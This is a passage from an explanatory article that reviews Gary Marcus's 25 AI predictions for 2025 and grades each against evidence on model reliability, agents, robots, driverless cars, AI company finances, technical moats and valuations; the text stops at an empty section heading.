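# Gary Marcus's 25 AI predictions for 2025 and the dispute over how they were graded

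## The 25 predictions and where they came from

Around New Year 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* where he expected artificial intelligence to be at the end of the year. Marcus is among the best-known critics of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or video on request, and most of his predictions were that existing limits would remain. He had high confidence in 17 predictions, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two. In December 2025 he reported that 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions had come true. Critics disputed which predictions had come true, how he counted them, and how much weight the result should carry as evidence of his judgement.

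### Marcus's case against large language models

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016, according to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an article critical of his views. He mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs underlie chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

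In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported "scaling laws", which described how language models improved predictably as they were trained on more data. Marcus replied in a 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that the laws were observations that might stop holding at any time, and that they measured skill at predicting words, which falls short of comprehension. He suspected that the field was already near "a point of diminishing returns", and cited research in which larger models became more fluent but not more trustworthy. He proposed neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic.

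Marcus's reason for expecting the errors to persist goes back to an experiment he ran in 1998. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that he had trained a small network to return whatever number it was given, using only even numbers written in binary. The network handled even numbers it hadn't seen before but failed systematically on odd ones. (Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so none of the training examples required a final 1.) Marcus concluded that neural networks interpolate well between their examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. He thinks today's far larger models have the same weakness, and that it causes their hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, which he prefers to call confabulations. If he is right, more data would make such failures rarer but wouldn't end them. Anyone who accepts this argument can predict with some confidence that hallucinations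 and reasoning errors will last another year, as Marcus does in items 6 to 8 of his list.

### Musk's forecast and the o3 preview

Marcus introduced his list as a reply to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI. In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes this remark and reports that Musk had previously expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2029. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for it.

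Musk's forecast was more hedged than the sentence Marcus quotes suggests. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) gives his date for AGI as "probably next year, within two years", which runs into 2026. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) also includes his condition that supplies of electricity and hardware keep up. Musk was an easy opponent because his predicted dates are often too early, as Morris points out, citing self-driving Teslas and a 2024 flight to Mars.

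The o3 preview was a harder test for Marcus. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3 as its newest reasoning model, an LLM further trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Goldman (2024) recalls that a month earlier, people in the field had been asking whether the scaling laws were failing. Marcus took that debate as confirmation of his own view. Then o3 did remarkably well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Willison (2024) reproduces the figures from François Chollet, the benchmark's creator: 75.7% within the standard limit on computing cost, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. Some observers immediately asked whether o3 was AGI. Chollet said it was not, because it still failed at a fair number of simple tasks.

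Marcus responded the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show, nearly all of it mathematics, coding and puzzles. Problems in those fields are fairly predictable, so a developer can generate many artificial practice problems in advance. Developers cannot do this for open-ended tasks, and Marcus saw no evidence that o3 could handle them reliably. He was also struck by the cost, which by one estimate was about 1,000 times that of paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do the same test. Only safety researchers could apply to use the model at that point, so nobody outside OpenAI could settle the matter.

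This episode is also the source of item 17, in which Marcus says he stands by three predictions he made an hour before the o3 announcement. He showed them only as an image, but he discussed each one in a post the next day, from which their substance can be reconstructed, though not their exact words. The predictions were roughly that people would be amazed, that once they could "dive in" they would find o3 was not reliable across the board, and that it would do best in bounded fields such as mathematics and coding and remain weak on open-ended problems. The second is the least certain part of this reconstruction, since Marcus mostly observes there that nobody had yet had the chance to dive in.

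### The list

The list dates from 31 December 2024 or 1 January 2025. Marcus calls a bet he signed on 30 December "yesterday's" and already refers to 2025 as "this year". He first reviews his earlier forecasts. He counts all seven of his main predictions for 2024 as essentially right, with a possible exception for o3, but admits he was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round. Several of the new items repeat his 2024 predictions for another year, including modest profits (item 3), unsolved hallucinations (7), the lack of a technical moat (18) and limited adoption by companies (20). A technical moat is a technical advantage that competitors cannot quickly copy. Item 9 concerns agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

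| Item | Confidence | Prediction for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | AGI will not arrive, despite Musk's claims. People will go on weakening the definition, or try to define it in financial terms. |
| 2 | High | No single system will solve more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks. Possibly none will solve even one reliably. |
| 3 | High | Profits from AI models will stay modest or nonexistent, while chip makers do well. |
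| 4 | High | US consumers will still have very little regulation to protect them from generative AI. Much of the world will look to Europe for guidance. |
| 5 | High | AI Safety Institutes will offer guidance but have little legal power to stop dangerous models. |
| 6 | High | Generative AI will remain unreliable. |
| 7 | High | It will still hallucinate. |
| 8 | High | It will still make reasoning errors. |
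| 9 | High | Agents will attract endless hype but be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. |
| 10 | High | Humanoid robots will attract hype too, but none will come close to Rosie the Robot, a fictional housekeeper. Their movements may impress; their grasp of a situation will not. |
| 11 | High | OpenAI will keep previewing products months or years before they are solid, affordable and widely available. |
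| 12 | High | AI will replace few radiologists, if any. |
| 13 | High | Driverless cars will operate in a modest number of cities, mainly Western and mainly in good weather. Human drivers will remain a large part of the economy. |
| 14 | High | Copyright lawsuits over generative AI will go on all year. |
| 15 | High | Power consumption will rise and remain a major problem, and few generative AI companies will be open about their usage. |
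| 16 | High | AI will replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. |
| 17 | High | (Reconstructed) o3 will amaze people, fall short of general reliability once they can try it, and do best in fields such as mathematics and coding. |
| 18 | Medium | Technical moats will remain elusive. US and Chinese models will converge, and some European ones will catch up. |
| 19 | Medium | Few companies, and fewer consumers, will adopt o3 widely, because it will not be robust enough for its price. |
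| 20 | Medium | Companies will keep experimenting with AI, but its adoption in full-scale production will remain tentative. |
| 21 | Medium | Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall. |
| 22 | Medium | Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will still have trouble with physics. |
| 23 | Medium | Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent. |
| 24 | Low | Generative AI may well be an important cause of a large-scale cyberattack. |
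| 25 | Low | There could still be no "GPT-5 level" model, in the sense of a huge leap in every area that the community recognises as one. |

In item 3, Marcus expects chip makers to prosper, reasoning that "shovels will continue to sell well throughout the gold rush". The closest he comes to predicting a crash is item 21, where he says with medium confidence that AI companies' valuations could start to fall.

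Marcus wrote some items in response to older forecasts by other people. Item 12 responds to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because machines would be better within five years. Marcus had already used that example and the robot housekeeper from item 10 in Nautilus in 2022.

### The bet behind item 2

Item 2 depends on a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten things that an AI system might do:

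1. Follow a new mainstream film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the standard of the New York Times, without hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
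5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

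They described four of these as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert's ability and four as pushing the most proficient humans to their limits. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those 10:1 odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs about 9%. The two later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Both also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet mainly decides who chooses the charity.

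A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide, with broad discretion. The judges will consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task could count even if no company has attempted it. A later clarification makes the mathematical task stricter by requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers.

Early forecasts favoured Marcus. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning. Brundage's 17% was far below the 91% he needed to break even. Forecasts on related Metaculus questions showed little general scepticism about AI. They stood at 99% for an AI that reliably answers questions about a novel before 2030, and at 90% for the conversion of proofs. The forecasters' doubts must have been mostly about the deadline and the prize-winning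 books, films and discoveries.

The 83% is of little use for judging item 2, which sets a different test. The bet allows three years and some tailoring of systems to tasks, and it requires eight successes. Item 2 allows one year and a single system, and five successes would refute it. Assuming that nobody expected a machine to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel in 2025, one system would still have had to master five of the other seven tasks for Marcus to be wrong.

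### How the items can be tested

Item 2 is nonetheless the most testable prediction on the list. It is the only one of the 25 that Taylor, who collects such forecasts every year and prefers specific ones, included in *2025 in AI predictions*. A single system that could do five of the tasks by 31 December 2025 would have made it false. Item 16 is the only other prediction that rests on a number, but it is less precise than it looks because Marcus does not say how to count the workers whom AI has "replaced". Its threshold is also generous, since the loss of one job in ten within a year would be an economic upheaval.

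Most of the high-confidence predictions are status-quo predictions, which say that something already true will stay true. Items 1, 4 to 8 and 10 to 15 are broadly of this type, as are items 18 and 22 in the medium-confidence group. Item 14, on copyright lawsuits, is the clearest example, because it would have been wrong only if every such suit over generative AI had ended before the end of 2025. A status-quo prediction is more valuable when more informed people expect the change it rules out. Hardly anyone can have expected all the lawsuits to end, but some people did expect AGI, or said they did after the o3 demonstration, so item 1 was a slightly riskier prediction.

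Marcus pointed his readers to an AI Digest survey of forecasts for AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents as unusually bullish, yet only half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, but the result suggests that Musk's date was very optimistic.

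Whether items 3, 9, 19, 20 and 23 came true is a matter of degree. Item 20 would be false if companies had moved decisively from trials to full-scale use, but Marcus doesn't say what share of companies would have to do so before adoption stopped being "tentative". Two people could reasonably grade him differently on the same figures. The same is true of "modest" profits in item 3.

Items 21, 24 and 25 state possibilities. In item 24, Marcus wrote that "we may well see" a large cyberattack. Taken literally, this cannot be proved wrong, because an attack could have been possible even if none happened. A grader has to read it as a forecast that the attack will happen, which is a stronger claim than Marcus made, and he also marked the prediction as low confidence. The remaining item, 17, contains three claims about one product. The first was a safe prediction, and the other two could not be graded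 until the product was released.

Several other items combine claims that could prove partly true and partly false. For example, US regulation might stay thin (item 4) without the rest of the world turning to Europe. Marcus gives no rule for scoring a half-right prediction.

The AI Digest survey had firmer resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true, so the size of an error could be measured. In one question, forecasters predicted the best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, an error of 7.1 percentage points. Most of Marcus's predictions can't be measured this way, and none of the 25 has a stated probability. "High confidence" might mean 70% or 99%. A forecaster who gave each of the 17 high-confidence predictions a 70% chance should expect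 about 12 to come true, while one who gave each 99% should be surprised by a single miss.

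## How the predictions about AI's abilities turned out

Twelve of the 25 predictions concern what AI systems would be able to do at the end of 2025. None had clearly failed by 31 December. Most were true, but three verdicts depend on how one reads "very narrow use cases" in item 9, "neurosymbolic" in item 23 and "community consensus" in item 25.

| Item | Subject | Verdict on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
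| 1 | AGI | True |
| 2 | Marcus-Brundage tasks | True |
| 6, 7, 8 | Unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors | True |
| 9 | Agents | True outside programming; within it, depends on the meaning of "narrow" and "reliable" |
| 10 | Humanoid robots | True |
| 13 | Driverless cars | True, though "mainly in the West" is doubtful |
| 17 | o3 | True as reconstructed |
| 22 | Sora's physics | True |
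| 23 | Neurosymbolic AI | True if an LLM that runs code counts; otherwise probably false |
| 25 | No "GPT-5 level" model | True if a lack of agreement about GPT-5 is enough |

### Errors that persisted while models improved

In items 6 to 8, Marcus predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt" generative AI. OpenAI's own test results for o3, published in April 2025, are enough to show that they did. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, about twice the rate of its predecessor o1 (16%). The smaller o4-mini reached 48%. OpenAI said o3's rate was higher than o1's because o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right as well as more wrong.

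In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that 4.8% of the model's answers contained major factual errors, compared with 22% of o3's. Both models reasoned before answering and could search the web, so these figures aren't comparable with the PersonQA scores.

Reasoning improved too. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. But a month later, GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess, Marcus (2025) reported in *GPT-5*. He found that it answered several of his first questions correctly but did badly when he tested it on images.

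AI systems also continued to fail at puzzles that ordinary people can do. The organisers of a competition on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the benchmark on which o3 had done so well, tested its puzzles on untrained members of the public. At least two people solved every puzzle, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, with between two and ten attempting each. The best AI systems were solving a little over half at the end of the year. (A typical person would not get full marks either, since different people solved different puzzles.)

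Marcus named no error rate, so 33% and 4.8% both fit his wording, and 1% would too. He would have been wrong only if errors had become so rare that users could stop looking for them. Some people expected this, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. But items 6 to 8 would also have come true if AI had made no progress that year.

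In February 2025 Marcus published mistakes he had found in ChatGPT. He had asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and the model left several states out. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd gave the same request to o1, which he had through a $20-a-month subscription, and got all 50 states. o1 also added a column for population density and, apparently without trouble, counted the vowels in the states' names, a variation on another of Marcus's questions. Todd conceded that the data probably still contained some mistakes.

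Todd saw a pattern going back to 2020, in which Marcus published problems that the current model couldn't solve and the next model solved most of them. The two men discussed the post on X, and Todd said afterwards that they had "smoothed things over a bit". Marcus came closest to answering Todd's argument in an article for Fortune (2025) later that month, which cited hallucinations that he and the mathematician Daniel Litt had found in reasoning models, the type Todd had accused him of ignoring. Todd was right that particular mistakes tended to disappear within a year or two, but Marcus's prediction was about the general kind of mistake, and he could still find new examples in the newest systems.

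### o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, which made it possible to grade item 17. Its preview in December had amazed people. A week after the release, Marcus argued in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* (2025) that the published model did not live up to that preview. OpenAI had announced a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10%. Differences in computing power and in the choice of problems may explain part of the gap. The PersonQA result is better evidence that o3 was not reliable across the board, since it comes from OpenAI and concerns simple facts. o3's strongest results were in mathematics and coding, as Marcus had expected. All three claims in the item therefore hold, as far as they can be reconstructed.

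On 7 August OpenAI released a model called GPT-5. Marcus had assumed that OpenAI would save that name for something remarkable, and he called this the prediction he "got most deeply wrong". The name alone does not refute item 25, however, which required a "huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus".

At its launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Many users were disappointed, and Marcus reports that 3,000 of them successfully petitioned for the return of an older model. On Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Neither fact is a good measure of how large the advance was, because people can miss an old model for its manner, and the odds compared OpenAI with its rivals rather than with its own earlier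 work. The programmer Simon Willison's assessment is more useful because he liked GPT-5. After two weeks of daily use, Willison (2025) called it his new favourite and said that it "rarely screws up", but also that it was "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before".

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to make a reasonable case that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, much as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so users had already seen much of the improvement when GPT-5 came out in August. Marcus, by contrast, judged GPT-5 "barely better" than Grok 4, which Musk's xAI had released a month earlier.

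Marcus needed only a lack of consensus that GPT-5 was a huge leap for item 25 to hold. The public disagreement is enough to show that, even though nobody surveyed "the community" and Marcus never said who belonged to it. Anyone who marks the item false has to replace his test with a benchmark comparison against GPT-4.

### Agents and the exception for programming

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* concludes that they did not. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes unsuccessfully trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies, also said that agents that browse the web "demo well" but did not yet work reliably enough for everyday use.

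*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game design, video and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. The test was severe, because an agent got no credit if it did most of a job well and spoiled the rest, but the result still strongly supports "far from reliable".

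In programming, however, Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) dates an important change to November 2025, when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5. Programmers could use it through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write, run and correct code by itself. Fowler had written code by hand for almost four decades and stopped at about that time. On 2 January 2026, Willison (2026) published a comment that Claude Code had "the potential to transform all of tech".

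Marcus had allowed for success in "very narrow use cases", so the verdict on item 9 depends partly on whether programming is one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would probably agree that it is. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, credits coding assistants with real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". But "very narrow" fits a task like booking a table better than it fits programming. Millions of people write software for a living, and an agent that can program can also automate a good deal of other work done on computers.

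Marcus has a better defence in the word "reliable". METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of those that take about 27 minutes. The year's best score on SWE-bench Verified left almost one problem in five unsolved. At the end of 2025, coding agents were extremely useful to people who checked their work, but a non-programmer could not safely let them do a large job unsupervised. Item 9 is therefore closer to true than false, even without the exception.

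### What counts as neurosymbolic

Claude Code later became Marcus's main example for item 23, the prediction that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent". In April 2026, after the tool's source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its centre. He described the file as largely a big set of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points, of a kind that the founders of AI would have recognised. He concluded that Claude Code was neurosymbolic and that this, rather than scaling, made it better. He also called Code Interpreter, the ChatGPT feature that runs programs, neurosymbolic, arguing that calling code means asking symbolic AI to do part of the work. In an earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he had already cited two leading models of 2025 as support for his view.

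Item 23 is true if an LLM that runs code counts as neurosymbolic, because such tools became a normal part of the leading models during 2025. But OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter in 2023, so by that definition neurosymbolic AI was already in wide use when Marcus made the prediction. Almost any product that wraps ordinary software around an LLM would also qualify. One critic online accused him of retreating from his old claim that LLMs were the wrong approach to a much weaker one. A defender replied with a 2018 passage in which Marcus said that deep learning should be "one tool among many" rather than abandoned.

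A narrower definition of neurosymbolic AI would require rules or logic to be part of how the system itself reasons. Under that definition, the best examples are specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, both from 2024. It is hard to find a large increase in 2025. In December Marcus wrote only that neurosymbolic AI was "starting to rise", which is less than he had predicted.

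His account of Claude Code's success is also open to doubt. Anthropic launched the tool in February 2025, but the jump that Fowler describes came nine months later, with a new model.

### Robots, cars and video

No company released a humanoid robot anything like Rosie in 2025 (item 10). Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, writes that people remotely controlled the robots in every in-person demonstration of handling objects, and that the machines ran for minutes on a battery and could not get up after a fall. One company's chief executive nevertheless expected humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks is not a neutral judge, because he had made the same prediction as Marcus, but heads of robot companies also called the field overhyped in a December Wall Street Journal report.

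For driverless cars (item 13), Brooks counts five US cities with a Waymo service: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Snow is rare or absent in all of them. An August estimate put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800 vehicles. Amazon's Zoox ran a limited service in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Marcus had specified cars in which no human has to attend to traffic. By a strict reading, even Waymo fell short, because during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December its cars blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

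The phrase "mainly in the West" is the weak part of item 13. Baidu's Apollo Go service operated in Wuhan, Beijing and other Chinese cities, and in October 2025 it reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. Its Chinese rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also ran services.

Sora still had trouble with physics (item 22). *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) tested video models by showing them the start of a filmed event, such as a collision, and comparing their continuations with what really happened. Sora scored 10%, where 100% means that the continuation is as close to the real event as two real recordings of the same event are to each other. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September and said that a missed basketball shot would now bounce off the backboard, whereas older models might move the ball into the hoop. It also said that the new model "makes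 plenty of mistakes".

### AGI and the ten tasks

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but no leading developer announced that year that it had succeeded. The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in April, and without an agreed test nobody could strictly disprove this. He was in a small minority, though, and item 1 is true by any demanding definition. OpenAI adopted the label only in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

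Item 2 was a riskier prediction. One set of prediction-market odds, in *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks in 2025. The bet's judges had no reason to rule on that question, so item 2 can only be graded by a rough count.

The tasks AI came closest to completing involved films, novels, short biographies and legal briefs. By the end of 2025, leading models could process a whole novel and answer questions about it, and some could do the same with hours of video. With web search, they could draft a decent obituary or brief, but not reliably. An error rate like GPT-5's 4.8% is too high for a newspaper's obituary page, and Brooks mentions lawyers and judges whose documents cited precedents that LLMs had made up.

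The remaining tasks were further off:

- **Video games.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game Pokémon Blue in May, but it took hundreds of hours and had help from specially written software. The task allows hours at most.
- **Code.** Agents could produce 10,000 lines, though not dependably without bugs. Marcus and Brundage also rule out programs that merely glue together existing libraries.
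- **Proofs.** In September the company Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had put a proof of the strong prime number theorem into computer-checkable form in three weeks. Human experts had guided it, and one theorem is a long way from 20 papers out of 20.
- **Books, screenplays and discoveries.** No AI had produced work of prize-winning standard with little or no human involvement.

A judge who ignored the word "reliably" could have credited a single system with four tasks, the most that item 2 allows, while a strict judge would have credited none. Marcus's December tally was consistent with either count. The prediction was compatible with a good deal of progress, as a reader noticed when rewriting Marcus's list in the voice of an AI enthusiast. The reader's version said that "up to 4" of the tasks could be solved in 2025.

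In 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, describes a wave of AI proofs covering dozens of theorems. When Astra appeared, Marcus still wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. gleem discusses his post in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

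## How the predictions about business, law and work turned out

The other 13 predictions concern business, law and work. The eight that Marcus marked "high confidence" held at the end of 2025, except for half of item 4. The rest did less well. Item 21, on valuations, was wrong as a forecast. The verdict on item 18 depends on what counts as a moat, and the verdict on item 24 depends on what counts as a "large-scale" attack.

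| Item | Subject | Verdict on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Profits | True |
| 4 | Regulation | True of the US; doubtful on Europe's influence |
| 5 | AI Safety Institutes | True |
| 11 | OpenAI's early previews | True |
| 12 | Radiologists | True |
| 14 | Copyright lawsuits | True |
| 15 | Power consumption | True |
| 16 | Jobs | True |
| 18 | Technical moats | Largely true of the US and China; false of Europe |
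| 19 | Adoption of o3 | Probably true, though perhaps not for the reason he gave |
| 20 | Adoption by companies | True of most companies |
| 21 | Valuations | False, unless "could well be" excuses it |
| 24 | Cyberattack | Depends on "large-scale" |

### Profits

OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025 and Anthropic's grew about twelvefold, but both lost far more money than in 2024. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had profits larger than either company's revenue.

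| $ billion | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2024 | Operating result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.7 | 13.1 | −8.8 | −20.9 |
| Anthropic | about 0.4 | 4.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| Nvidia (years ending in the following January) | 130.5 | 215.9 | +81.5 | +130.4 |

Only Nvidia published its figures at the time, in its annual results in February (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from audited accounts obtained by Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the industry's finances. Zitron notes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times verified the accounts. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) still reserved judgement on leaked numbers. For Anthropic's figures, Dina (2026) relays in *We must pay Google the difference* what Reuters found in a draft of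 the company's share prospectus.

The companies' net losses were even larger, at $38.5 billion for OpenAI and $42 billion for Anthropic. Much of that came from accounting charges, recorded because investors' convertible securities had risen in value. The operating loss excludes these charges, so it is the better measure for item 3.

Item 3 could hold despite such growth because costs grew too. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure alone, more than its revenue. Both companies lost less per dollar of revenue than in 2024, but Marcus had predicted the level of profits, not their trend.

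OpenAI's accounts offer rough, partial support for the possible defence that these losses are an investment in future models and that existing models already pay for themselves. Its revenue exceeded the direct cost of providing its services by about $5.6 billion. But sales, marketing and administration cost another $7.3 billion, so OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion even if it had spent nothing on research. Google and Microsoft made large profits in 2025, but neither reports how much its AI models earn.

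Item 3 was a safe prediction. Fortune (2025) describes documents from that summer in which OpenAI told investors to expect heavy losses for years and meaningful profits only by 2030. The prediction did not address revenue growth, which was the surprise of 2025 and which even the forecaster Ajeya Cotra greatly underestimated. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operating loss shrank to $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

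### Moats

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone could run or modify the model. The release was strong early support for item 18, in which Marcus predicted that technical moats (lasting advantages over competitors) would remain elusive and that US and Chinese models would converge.

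OpenAI's lead over other American companies was also short-lived. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 at the end of March, and o3 147.1 in mid-April. The margins of error for Gemini and o3 overlap, so it isn't certain that OpenAI had retaken the lead.

But the same index also provides the best evidence against Marcus. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. At the pace of progress since the first reasoning models, seven months equals about eight points on the index, slightly more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI also found that models with published weights, from any country, trailed the best models by an average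 of three months.

No single technique gave anyone a technical moat in 2025. Reasoning models were OpenAI's major discovery of 2024, and within a year every serious developer had one. The leaders stayed ahead because they kept finding new improvements, helped by having more computing power and money than their followers. Those advantages are real, but they aren't what Marcus meant by a technical moat. His word "convergence" is harder to defend, since the followers remained several months behind.

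He also predicted that some European systems would catch up, and they didn't. The strongest European developer, the French company Mistral, released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and claimed only that it matched the best open-weight models.

### Valuations

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, in the funding round that Marcus admitted he had not foreseen. The valuation rose to $300 billion in a 2025 round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and to $500 billion in October 2025, when employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, points out that a price set in an employee sale is separate from one set in a funding round, but even $300 billion was almost double the October 2024 valuation.

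Anthropic's value rose faster. It was $61.5 billion in March, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025), and in September Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $183 billion. In November, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion at a reported valuation of $350 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025) reports that this money was to form part of a later funding round, so $183 billion is the last firm figure for the year.

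Item 21 therefore failed as a forecast. Nvidia's shares did drop 17% on 27 January, when investors were alarmed by DeepSeek's R1, and Oracle's lost about 40% between a September peak and the end of the year. But Nvidia soon recovered and became the first company worth $5 trillion, and even Oracle's shares finished 2025 higher than they had started.

Others shared Marcus's view that prices were too high. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft in the same deal in which Microsoft invested in Anthropic, and Semafor's *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025) warns that such circular payments may only look like value creation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom. These are reasons to expect a fall at some point, but a prediction about 2025 needed the fall to come that year. Marcus hedged by writing that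 2025 "could well be" the year and by adding the saying that a market can stay irrational for longer than a sceptic can stay solvent. By June 2026, according to Garfinkle, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion.

### Trying AI and depending on it

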